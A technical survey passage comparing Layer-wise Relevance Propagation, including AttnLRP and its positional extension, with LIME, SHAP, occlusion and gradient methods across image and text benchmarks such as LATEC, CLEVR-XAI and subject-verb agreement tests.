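When three factors are multiplied one after another, sharing relevance equally at each multiplication gives half to the factor that enters last and a quarter to each of the other two. Equal sharing agrees with Shapley values for a single multiplication, but not for a chain of them. Because the result depends on the order of multiplication, it violates implementation invariance, a failure that batch normalization also causes in image networks.

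To test this in a trained network, the paper used attention without softmax on small images of handwritten digits. Without softmax, $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal, so two networks with the same weights can compute the same function while multiplying in a different order. The correlation between their AttnLRP attributions was 0.79 instead of 1, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

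An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is flawed but does not measure how much the flaw affects real language models.

For softmax, the paper compared AttnLRP with constant attention weights on BERT, fine-tuned on two sets of movie reviews: SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains much longer reviews. The deletion score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first, and higher is better.

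| Dataset | Attribution | Correlation with leave-one-out | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | Constant attention weights | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, treating attention weights as constants gave relevance values that agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than those from the softmax rule. Applying this change to only some of BERT's 12 layers showed that most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. The paper suggests two reasons why the softmax rule fails. When the attention scores are all equal, the attention weights reflect a default rather than evidence from the input. When the scores are large but similar, the local gradient does not predict the effect of removing a token entirely.

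However, holding the attention weights constant removes both the softmax rule and the equal split of relevance between weights and values, so the comparison cannot show how much of the error comes from softmax alone. On IMDB, the correlations were almost the same.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its deletion score was less than half that of either LRP version. Like any occlusion score, it undervalues redundant words, which are common in long reviews. In the example head, if both values were 1, masking either token would shift all the attention to the other and leave the output at 1, so leave-one-out would give both tokens zero. Holding the attention weights constant would give them 0.8 and 0.2. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weaker evidence against AttnLRP than the dependence on multiplication order.

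### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores token order, so transformers need a separate positional encoding. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that earlier LRP methods for transformers discarded the relevance of this encoding. They describe an extreme case in which a model's queries and keys are always zero and its values are constant, so its output depends only on the positions. The earlier rules give every token in this model a score of zero.

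Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the token vector $E_i$ before the first layer. The vector can be learned or built from sine and cosine functions. In both cases, the epsilon rule for sums determines its share of the relevance of the result $z_i$:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i)$$

In the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, an image transformer, positions received about 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance.

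Llama and many other language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation is a multiplication, so Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's rule for products. In every layer, this rule assigns half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the token's position.

A third type of encoding, ALiBi, adjusts each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. The method first applies the epsilon rule to the sum of the score and the adjustment, then to the difference between the two position numbers. The shares from the second step depend on where the numbering starts, which is undesirable because the encoding depends only on the distance. For tokens at positions 3 and 1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, but if the numbering started 100 higher, they would be 51.5 and −50.5. Bakish and colleagues tested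 their method on Llama models and DeiT, which do not use ALiBi.

A token's final score is the sum of its own positive relevance and the positive relevance of its position in every layer. The rules conserve relevance until this step, which drops all negative relevance. The scores therefore no longer sum to the output and cannot show evidence against a class.

Much of the improvement over AttnLRP depends on this last step. In one perturbation test on Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on IMDB, where higher scores are better, the full method scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779. Without the separate positive totals for each layer, the new method scored 0.759, below AttnLRP. On DeiT, the full method was better at identifying patches that could be removed without harm, by an average of 4 points, but when the most relevant patches were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons.

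### Networks covered by each set of rules

The evidence for each set of rules comes from a limited range of networks. The table lists the networks on which the rules outperformed a gradient-based method or an earlier version of LRP by at least one measure.

| Rules | Text and graph networks | Image transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | LSTM with one hidden layer | None |
| Constant attention weights and normalization | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and 3.2, Flan-T5-XL; Graphormer, a transformer for graphs | ViT-B/16, with the gamma rule in linear layers |
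| AttnLRP | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and 3.2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5-XL | ViT-B/16, with the gamma rule in linear layers |
| AttnLRP with positions | Llama 2 7B, TinyLlama, Llama 3 8B | DeiT |

Several papers from 2026 apply AttnLRP's approach to other tasks while keeping its central rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses it for language models that also accept images. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* adapts it to transformers that forecast time series, using gradient times input with modified derivatives. *Does Explainability Transfer?* includes it in a benchmark of image transformers and convolutional networks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes software that applies LRP rules automatically to a network's computation graph. Where these applications split relevance equally between the factors of a product, their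 scores still depend on the order of multiplication.

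## Comparisons with LIME and SHAP on image models

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), an early large test of LRP on photographs, did not include LIME or SHAP because neither existed yet. It compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and with deconvolution, an older method that sends the output signal back through the network's filters and drops negative values along the way.

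The test used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397; the last two collections show scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Samek and colleagues replaced the 100 most relevant patches of 9 × 9 pixels in each image with random colors, altering 15.7% of the picture. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than replacing patches in random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained on MIT Places, whose images differ from those in SUN397. They suggest that the gradient may mean little where the network never learned a sensible function.

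LRP did better in the test than two weak baseline methods, but the test did not include occlusion or gradient times input. One of the LRP versions used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is nearly the same as gradient times input. Part of LRP's advantage may therefore have come from multiplying by the pixel values rather than from its propagation rules.

### A benchmark of 17 methods

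Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared LRP with LIME and several versions of SHAP. Their benchmark, LATEC, scores 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics. Its image tests use ImageNet photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures. Each dataset is tested with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and an image transformer, DeiT.

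Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), and three measure complexity (how many pixels share the relevance). Klein and colleagues scored 50 inputs for every combination of dataset, network, method and metric, then ranked the methods on each metric. The table gives average ranks on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

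| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | about 5.7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

LRP ranked above both LIME and Kernel SHAP on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics, though usually only one or two places above Kernel SHAP. All three did poorly compared with the other methods. Gradient times input, which doesn't require choosing propagation rules, did much better than LRP.

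The top two methods, Expected Gradients and Deep SHAP, also belong to the SHAP family. Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and Deep SHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT scores. Both use backward passes, unlike Kernel SHAP. Klein and colleagues found no correlation between the rankings of these three methods. On images, LRP did better than Kernel SHAP but much worse than the other two, so whether SHAP is more faithful than LRP depends on the version of SHAP.

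The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP also depend heavily on how Klein and colleagues ran them. To save time, they divided each image into a fixed grid of 16 × 16 pixel squares (196 squares for a 224 × 224 pixel image) instead of superpixels that follow the edges of objects. They used only 10 random masks per explanation, while LIME's image software uses 1,000 by default.

Many sets of 196 coefficients fit ten outputs equally well, and which set the regression returns depends on its penalty. LIME used the lasso, which in this situation generally gives nonzero scores to at most ten squares. An important square can easily score zero because the ten masks did not separate its effect from that of other squares.

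Klein and colleagues chose these settings by looking at explanations for five inputs per dataset. They later checked whether other settings would change the results, but only for Expected Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The benchmark therefore shows that LRP was more faithful than LIME and Kernel SHAP when those two used very few samples, but not how the methods would compare with 1,000 masks and well-chosen superpixels.

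The small number of masks may also explain much of the poor robustness of LIME and SHAP. Each run draws new masks, so the scores can change between runs on the same input.

The three complexity metrics treat every pixel separately, so a map that scatters relevance over a few isolated pixels counts as simpler than one that marks a single compact region. This makes LRP's perfect complexity rank less impressive. Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, had an average rank of 12.0 although its maps look simple to a person. Klein and colleagues suspect that LRP's concentration on few pixels also lowers its faithfulness by leaving out others that matter.

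They also kept only positive scores for every method. This makes the maps easier to compare, but it removes the evidence against a class, which LRP, LIME and SHAP can all represent.

### Volumes, point clouds and transformers

LIME and Kernel SHAP did better on LATEC's three-dimensional data, which includes medical volumes (3D images of organs, adrenal glands and blood vessels) and point clouds (lists of points in space that describe an object's surface).

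| Data | Methods ranked | LIME | Kernel SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Volumes | 17 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.4 |

The average faithfulness ranks for volumes call for some caution because three of the eleven metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order, although they use different formulas. Counting those three as one metric gives average ranks of 10.1 for LIME, 9.9 for Kernel SHAP and 12.6 for LRP, so LRP still ranks below the other two methods.

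Klein and colleagues attribute the good results on point clouds to their lower dimension. A 224 × 224-pixel color image contains 150,528 numbers, while a cloud of 1,024 points contains 3,072. But LIME's regression works on features, and the point cloud has more of these than the image. Each point is a separate feature, so the same ten masks have to determine 1,024 coefficients instead of 196.

The size of the features is a more likely reason. On images, LIME gives each group of 256 pixels a single score, while many of the tests remove smaller groups. On point clouds, LIME scores individual points, and most of the tests also remove individual points. LIME also used ridge regression on point clouds, which can give every point a nonzero score.

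The choice of network matters too, especially for LRP. Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately for transformers and for the other networks. The next table gives each method's faithfulness rank, with ties counted as halves.

| Data and network | Methods ranked | LIME | Kernel SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, convolutional | 14 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Images, transformer | 17 | 16.5 | 15 | 16.5 |
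| Volumes, convolutional | 14 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Volumes, transformer | 17 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Point clouds, other networks | 11 | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Point clouds, transformer | 14 | 2 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

LRP loses its lead over LIME on image transformers, where the two tie for last place. Its robustness ranking on images also drops, from a tie for first on convolutional networks to 14th on DeiT. On point clouds, LRP does better than Kernel SHAP for the non-transformer networks but far worse for the transformer.

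The propagation rules probably explain much of this drop. On convolutional networks, Klein and colleagues used the epsilon rule in linear layers and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ in most other layers. On transformers, they used a rule that keeps only positive contributions in every layer. They did not test AttnLRP or the method that holds attention weights constant, so LATEC's poor result for LRP on DeiT does not apply to either.

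LATEC also includes LRP attention, which Chefer and colleagues developed for transformers. It uses relevance scores to filter the attention weights in each layer, combines the filtered weights across layers and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Unlike LRP, it does not pass relevance all the way to the pixels. On DeiT, LRP attention ranked second for faithfulness, while plain LRP tied for last. On the point cloud transformer, the two tied near the bottom. A good result for one method therefore does not imply a good result for the other.

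The methods ranked much the same on photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures. For these methods and settings, there is no sign that medical images favor LIME or Kernel SHAP.

### Why the rankings conflict

LRP attention's average rank of 7.5 is unremarkable, but it obscures strong disagreement between metrics. The method ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed about each method more than random rankings would. They usually did for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and Deep SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input and DeepLIFT.

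One cause is the size of the regions that a test removes. Occlusion slides a 50 × 50 pixel window across the image, so it scores regions. It ranked 3rd on a test that replaces whole patches, but 16th on pixel-flipping and 15th on a deletion test that removes 50 pixels at a time. The deletion test also puts LIME at a disadvantage. Each of LIME's squares contains 256 pixels with identical scores, so the test takes more than five steps to remove one square and removes its pixels in an arbitrary order. With LRP, the test can remove the 50 highest-scoring pixels from anywhere in the image.

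This result only partly supports the worry that deletion tests favor perturbation-based methods. Occlusion benefited from a test that resembles it, but LIME and Kernel SHAP, which also remove parts of the image, ranked 16th and 17th on the same patch test. Their random masks remove about half of the image at once, whereas the test removes a few small patches from an otherwise complete image.

The way a test fills in missing pixels also affects how methods rank. ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, replaces each missing pixel with a slightly noisy estimate based on its neighbors, which keeps the image more natural. DeepLIFT ranked 2nd on the ordinary deletion test but 14th on ROAD.

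ROAD is also the only faithfulness metric on which LIME (10th) and Kernel SHAP (11th) ranked above LRP (16th). Klein and colleagues found that ROAD's rankings correlated negatively with those of the pixel-by-pixel tests. This suggests that methods with fine-grained maps score better on those tests partly because ordinary deletion creates unnatural images. But one metric is not conclusive, particularly since ROAD needs careful tuning. With the wrong amount of noise, its results are all 0 or all 1.

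LRP's best faithfulness result, a first-place rank on sufficiency, is also its least informative. Sufficiency measures whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same predicted label. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this works badly on ImageNet because, with 1,000 possible labels, a sample of 50 images will contain few that share one. Without sufficiency, LRP's average faithfulness rank on images worsens from 12.5 to 13.6, compared with 14.9 for Kernel SHAP and 15.3 for LIME.

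Even similar tests on the same networks can disagree. Binder and colleagues ran a blurring test on networks including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient times input. LATEC's patch test used patches of almost the same size but filled them with random colors, and LRP ranked 15th, behind gradient times input, which ranked 7th.

LATEC's patch ranks also include DeiT and two other datasets, which accounts for some of the difference. But even on LATEC's convolutional networks, gradient times input was slightly ahead of LRP when all the faithfulness metrics were combined. The two studies used different propagation rules and different fillings, so it is impossible to tell from them which difference mattered more. Testing whether LRP is more faithful than another method on a particular network requires fixing both the propagation rule and the filling.

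### Scenes with known relevant objects

Another way to avoid unnatural images is to leave the input unchanged and compare the map with a known answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) did this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, using computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain gray surface. Each picture contains 3 to 10 objects and comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

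The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting or comparing objects. A program generates the scenes and the questions, so the pixels that belong to the relevant object are known. Arras and colleagues trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, then measured whether its relevance maps highlighted the right object.

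They used two measures. Let $G$ be the set of pixels in the relevant object, $K$ their number, $R_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$, and $P_K$ the $K$ pixels with the highest relevance. Then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

If an image has five pixels with relevance 6, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the first two belong to the object, then the object holds 7 of the 10 units of relevance and the mass accuracy is 0.7. The two highest scores are 6 and 2, and only the first is inside the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

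Mass accuracy was measured on simple questions that the network answered correctly. Excitation Backprop is the same as using the z+ rule in every layer.

| Method | All questions | Very confident answers | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

These scores are high, since a map that spread relevance evenly would score 0.05 for an object that covers 5% of the picture. LRP, Excitation Backprop and integrated gradients all placed more than 90% of the relevance on objects of some kind, so most of the relevance that integrated gradients misplaced went to the wrong objects rather than the background.

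Arras and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of their CLEVR-XAI evaluation. They wanted methods that use only the original input and the trained network, and that give the same map every time, although they made an exception for two that average over noisy copies of the image. The evaluation therefore provides evidence that LRP points to the right object more reliably than gradient-based methods, but no evidence about LIME or SHAP.

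Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with the average color of the training images as its baseline, but 0.27 with a black image. Kernel SHAP also replaces missing parts of an image with a baseline, so a poor choice could harm it in a similar way.

Two choices by Arras and colleagues make the absolute numbers higher than they would be in ordinary use. They tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored best on these same questions. They also tried ten ways of combining the scores of a pixel's three color channels, and squaring the scores gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring favors maps with a few strong peaks. In the five-pixel example, it raises the mass accuracy from 0.7 to 0.88, although the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

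The best version of LRP used $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in every hidden layer and the bounded-input rule for pixels. The epsilon rule did very badly when used in every layer. The best-performing rules are close to the ones that make maps insensitive to the class on ordinary image networks, so it is unclear what high accuracy on this benchmark proves.

### What an object mask can test

The gray background of a CLEVR-XAI image is the same everywhere and carries no information about the answer, so a relevance map is wrong if an object mask shows that most of its relevance falls on the background. This test does not work on photographs, where a network may rely on the background.

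A network might use shadows or nearby shapes, so it is harder to show that relevance must lie on the object itself. Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about color, which can be answered only from the object's own pixels. The accuracy of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. This small increase supports using the masks for the other simple questions too.

But a high score doesn't show that the map describes the network's reasoning. A program that read the question and highlighted the right object would score perfectly without using the network. The mask also doesn't show whether a part of the object counted for or against the answer.

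The mask also doesn't depend on the answer. If the question asks for the shape of the tiny cyan object, the relevant pixels are the same whether the map explains the answer "sphere" or "cube", so a method is not penalized for giving both answers the same map.

The $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ rule did this in the replication by Sixt and Landgraf described earlier. They chose wrong answers from the same category as the right one, such as another shape. After they scaled the maps from 0 to 1, changing the question produced roughly ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 as changing the answer did.

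Some similarity between the two maps is reasonable, because the evidence for "cube" and for "sphere" lies on the same object. But the edges and curves that support one shape should count against the other.

Arras and colleagues are not surprised when an ordinary image classifier's heatmaps for different classes look alike, because the network processes the image in much the same way for every class until its last layer. They consider it more useful to test whether a heatmap changes with the question in visual question answering, because the question changes the network's hidden activations. This is a fair reason to use CLEVR-XAI to test whether a method finds the objects a network attended to, but the test does not help explain why the network preferred one class to another.

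A test of whether a map depends on the class being explained needs a correct region that changes with the class, as in the grid of four photographs that Rao and colleagues used. A map that stays the same cannot score well for every class on this grid.

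## Comparisons with LIME and SHAP on text models

Grammar can determine which word a correct explanation should highlight, whereas photographs rarely have such a known answer. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because of "children", so if a network predicts "are" from the words before it, "children" should score highly. Tests of this kind have compared LRP with a version of LIME on recurrent networks. Direct comparisons of LRP with LIME or Kernel SHAP on transformer language models are hard to find, and most of the evidence for these models comes from comparisons with gradients or simpler perturbation-based methods.

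### Scoring and removing words

A network represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. LRP assigns relevance to every entry of this vector, so one more step is necessary to get a single score for word $t$:

$$R_t = \sum_j R_{t,j}$$

If an embedding has three entries with relevance 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, the word's score is their sum, 0.6. Summing preserves the total relevance and its sign. Using the vector's length would give 0.99, and no word could count as evidence against a class, because a length is never negative. If the network splits a word into several tokens, their scores are added in the same way. LIME and SHAP do not need this step because they treat each word as one feature.

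Removing a word from a text is harder than removing a patch from an image. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages its results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, which shortens the text; setting the attention paid to it to zero; and replacing it with a special mask token. Other studies replace the token's embedding with zeros.

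Removing a word can break the grammar. Without "children", the example begins "the with the telescope", and a network could treat "telescope" as the subject. The change in output then reflects the broken sentence as well as the missing word. This problem affects LIME and SHAP, as well as the deletion tests that researchers use to judge every method.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether scores have the correct sign. They removed the token with the largest absolute score and checked whether the network's confidence moved in the direction that the sign implied. Most of the nine methods did poorly on this test, and raw attention weights, which are never negative, did worst. Two of the methods used LRP to score attention weights, but neither propagated relevance all the way to the tokens.

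### Early word-deletion tests

In 2016, Arras and colleagues adapted the deletion test to document classifiers. Their procedure, as described by Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, deletes the most relevant words first from correctly classified documents and measures how quickly accuracy falls. In misclassified documents, it deletes the least relevant words first, and accuracy should rise.

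LRP outperformed gradient magnitude on a convolutional network that classified newsgroup posts, and again in 2017 on an LSTM. Gradient magnitude was a weak baseline because it does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Ancona and colleagues ran the same test on an LSTM that classified text as positive or negative, and got a different result. Occluding one word at a time and gradient times input tied for first, while LRP and DeepLIFT did worse. One likely reason is that Ancona and colleagues let relevance flow into the LSTM's gates, whereas Arras and colleagues assigned them no relevance. The test also resembles occlusion, which gives occlusion an advantage.

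Arras and colleagues also ran a test that didn't involve deleting words. They represented each document as a relevance-weighted sum of its word embeddings and classified it by its nearest neighbors. Weighting by LRP relevance gave better results than weighting by gradient size. This shows that LRP finds words informative about the topic, but not that the network relied on them.

### Hybrid documents

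Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that leave sentences intact. For the first, they shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews or newsgroup posts, joined them into documents of ten sentences each, and had a network classify each document. If the network classified a document as "electronics", the word that the explanation method scored highest should come from a sentence in an electronics post. A method's accuracy is the share of documents for which this holds.

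They trained five networks on each collection: a convolutional network, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network) and a partly convolutional variant of each recurrent network. The Yelp networks had two classes and the newsgroup networks had 20. LRP used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and gave no relevance to gates.

The original LIME removes random words, which Poerner and colleagues considered unsuitable for networks sensitive to word order. Their variant, LIMSSE, draws 3,000 substrings of one to six consecutive words and runs the network on each substring alone. It then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the coefficients as word scores.

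The table shows accuracy averaged over the networks. The last two columns are for tests described below.

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Words marked by a person | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, fitted to logits | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| LRP | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
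| Random word | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE did best on both collections, although its lead over LRP was small. The task suits LIMSSE because a short phrase is often enough to identify a topic or an opinion. The test also checks only each method's top-scoring word. In one review where both methods' top words were acceptable, Poerner and colleagues found LRP's explanation cleaner, with relevance on fewer words.

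LIMSSE needs numerical outputs to do this well. A version given only the predicted class scored 0.80 instead of 0.86 on newsgroups, and about 0.43 instead of 0.64 in the test on subjects.

Part of LRP's deficit on Yelp comes from starting the backward pass at a single logit. With two classes, a network can predict "positive" by raising the positive logit or by lowering the negative one. Suppose "great" raises the positive logit by 0.5 and lowers the negative logit by 2. An explanation of the positive logit assigns the word 0.5, although the word changed the difference between the logits by 2.5. When Poerner and colleagues instead explained the probability, which depends on both logits, the accuracy of gradient times input on the convolutional network rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

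LRP and gradient times input had identical accuracies in all three tests on convolutional networks (0.86, 0.89 and 0.79), as expected, because the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks. LRP's advantage over gradient times input in the table therefore comes entirely from the recurrent networks, where its treatment of gates makes a difference.

### Words that people marked

The third column of the table shows results on a benchmark by Mohseni and Ragan of 188 newsgroup posts about medicine and electronics. For each post, a person listed the relevant words, and a method succeeds if its top word is on the list. LIMSSE again came first, but its lead of four percentage points over LRP amounts to only about six posts, because Poerner and colleagues discarded misclassified posts, which left about 140 for each network.

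The differences from the simpler methods were much larger. On the LSTM, LRP chose a listed word for 74% of posts, compared with 19% for occlusion and 14% for gradient times input.

However, comparing explanations with a person's list of words measures plausibility and can penalize a faithful explanation. In one electronics post, LRP highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which the annotator had not listed. Of the name's 13 occurrences in the collection, 11 were in electronics posts, so the network had probably learned to use it. LIME exposed the same kind of shortcut in the classifier for posts on religion, which used the word "Posting".

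Explanations can also be judged by how well people can use them. Ribeiro and colleagues asked non-experts to use LIME's explanations to remove misleading words from a training set. This is closer to real use than checking whether explanations match a list, but the experiment compared only variants of LIME, so it doesn't show how LIME compares with LRP.

### Subject-verb agreement in recurrent networks

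For their second test, Poerner and colleagues trained four recurrent networks to read the start of a Wikipedia sentence and predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject.

LRP and DeepLIFT found the subject in 89% of cases and LIMSSE in 64%. Always choosing the word directly before the verb would have found it in 67%. LIMSSE fails because it never runs the network on the whole sentence. In "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", the subject is the tenth word before the verb. No six-word substring contains both "children" and "telescope", so LIMSSE's samples cannot reveal that the first noun, rather than the second, determines the verb's number. LIMSSE tends to highlight any noun that matches the verb in number.

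This weakness comes from using short substrings, not from perturbation in general. Occlusion, which replaces one embedding with zeros and leaves the rest of the sentence in place, found the subject in 87% of cases, almost as often as LRP. The original LIME and Kernel SHAP also keep words from the whole sentence, although with many gaps. Poerner and colleagues tested neither, so LIMSSE's result does not show how well they would do.

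Accuracy also depended on how words were removed. Cutting a word out instead of replacing it with zeros lowered accuracy on subjects from 0.87 to 0.80, probably because a placeholder disturbs the syntax less. Cutting out a window of seven words lowered it further, to 0.74. On the newsgroup mixtures, the larger window raised accuracy from 0.73 to 0.80, since several words there often support the same topic. A user of occlusion has to choose a window size without knowing whether a larger one will raise or lower accuracy.

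The gap between LRP and LIMSSE was smaller when the network was wrong, which is when explanations are most useful for debugging. Poerner and colleagues checked whether the top word was a noun with the number that the network had predicted. LRP's accuracy was 0.94 and LIMSSE's 0.77 for correct predictions, compared with 0.58 and 0.53 for incorrect ones, where a random word scored 0.12. A noun close to the verb may cause many of the network's errors, and the short substrings that LIMSSE uses can contain that noun.

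Even this ground truth is imperfect. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb should be plural, but a method that chose it would get no credit.

### Subject-verb agreement in transformers

In 2025, Arras and colleagues built a similar benchmark for transformers from about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. In every sentence, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as in "the children with the telescope". GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 receive only the words before the verb, while BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked.

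The token scores explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. Using the difference avoids the problem with single logits on Yelp. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | AttnLRP | LRP, constant attention weights | ALTI-Logit | Size of gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
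| BERT base | 0.78 | 0.69 | – | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | 0.64 | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit divides the logit among the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It traces the attention part back to the input tokens, but not the feed-forward part. It was the best method on GPT-2, but AttnLRP clearly outperformed it on Llama. The random scores are lower for BERT because its inputs are longer, with a median of 28 tokens compared with eight or nine for the other models.

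Gradient times input was close to random on GPT-2 and far behind both versions of LRP everywhere. The rules for attention and normalization therefore matter much more here than LRP's rules did on Poerner and colleagues' convolutional networks. The size of the gradient, which did badly in the early studies, tied with AttnLRP on BERT base but was only slightly above random on Llama.

Another measure shows how easily a ground-truth test can mislead. It counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. Random scores are right half the time. AttnLRP and LRP with constant attention weights did worse than that on every model, although they were good at finding the subject. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure wrongly assumes that words outside the subject can't support the correct verb form.

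Errors in the annotations can have an equally large effect. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a measure that equals 1 when the subject always ranks first.

Arras and colleagues included no perturbation-based methods, citing the computation needed to run the model on every changed input. LIMSSE's poor result on recurrent networks doesn't show how such methods would have performed in their comparison, because the networks, the sentences and the measure all differ. Neither benchmark tests whether LRP finds subjects in Llama more reliably than Kernel SHAP.

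### Deletion tests on transformers

Achtibat and colleagues state that AttnLRP outperforms existing methods, including perturbation-based ones, by a large margin. Arras and colleagues list its competitors as LRP with constant attention weights, several attention-based methods and several gradient-based ones. One of the attention-based methods, AtMan, also uses perturbation, but it suppresses tokens in the network's attention weights instead of removing them from the input. Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, AtMan needs access to the network's internals, so AttnLRP's better results are only indirect evidence about those two. The AttnLRP paper includes Kernel SHAP in a comparison of heatmaps for a photograph of a dog.

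*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares LRP with leave-one-out. This comparison is more relevant to users of LIME or SHAP because leave-one-out masks the input, as they do. An earlier section gave the overall deletion scores. The two curves behind those scores, for single sentences from movie reviews, show that the methods have different strengths.

| Attribution | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
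|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| Attention rollout | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.48 |

AttnLRP was best at finding the tokens that the prediction depended on, and leave-one-out was best at finding the tokens that could be removed with little effect. Integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, did worse than both versions of LRP on each curve. On long reviews, integrated gradients had an overall score of −0.72, which means removing the tokens it ranked most relevant harmed the prediction less than removing those it ranked least relevant.

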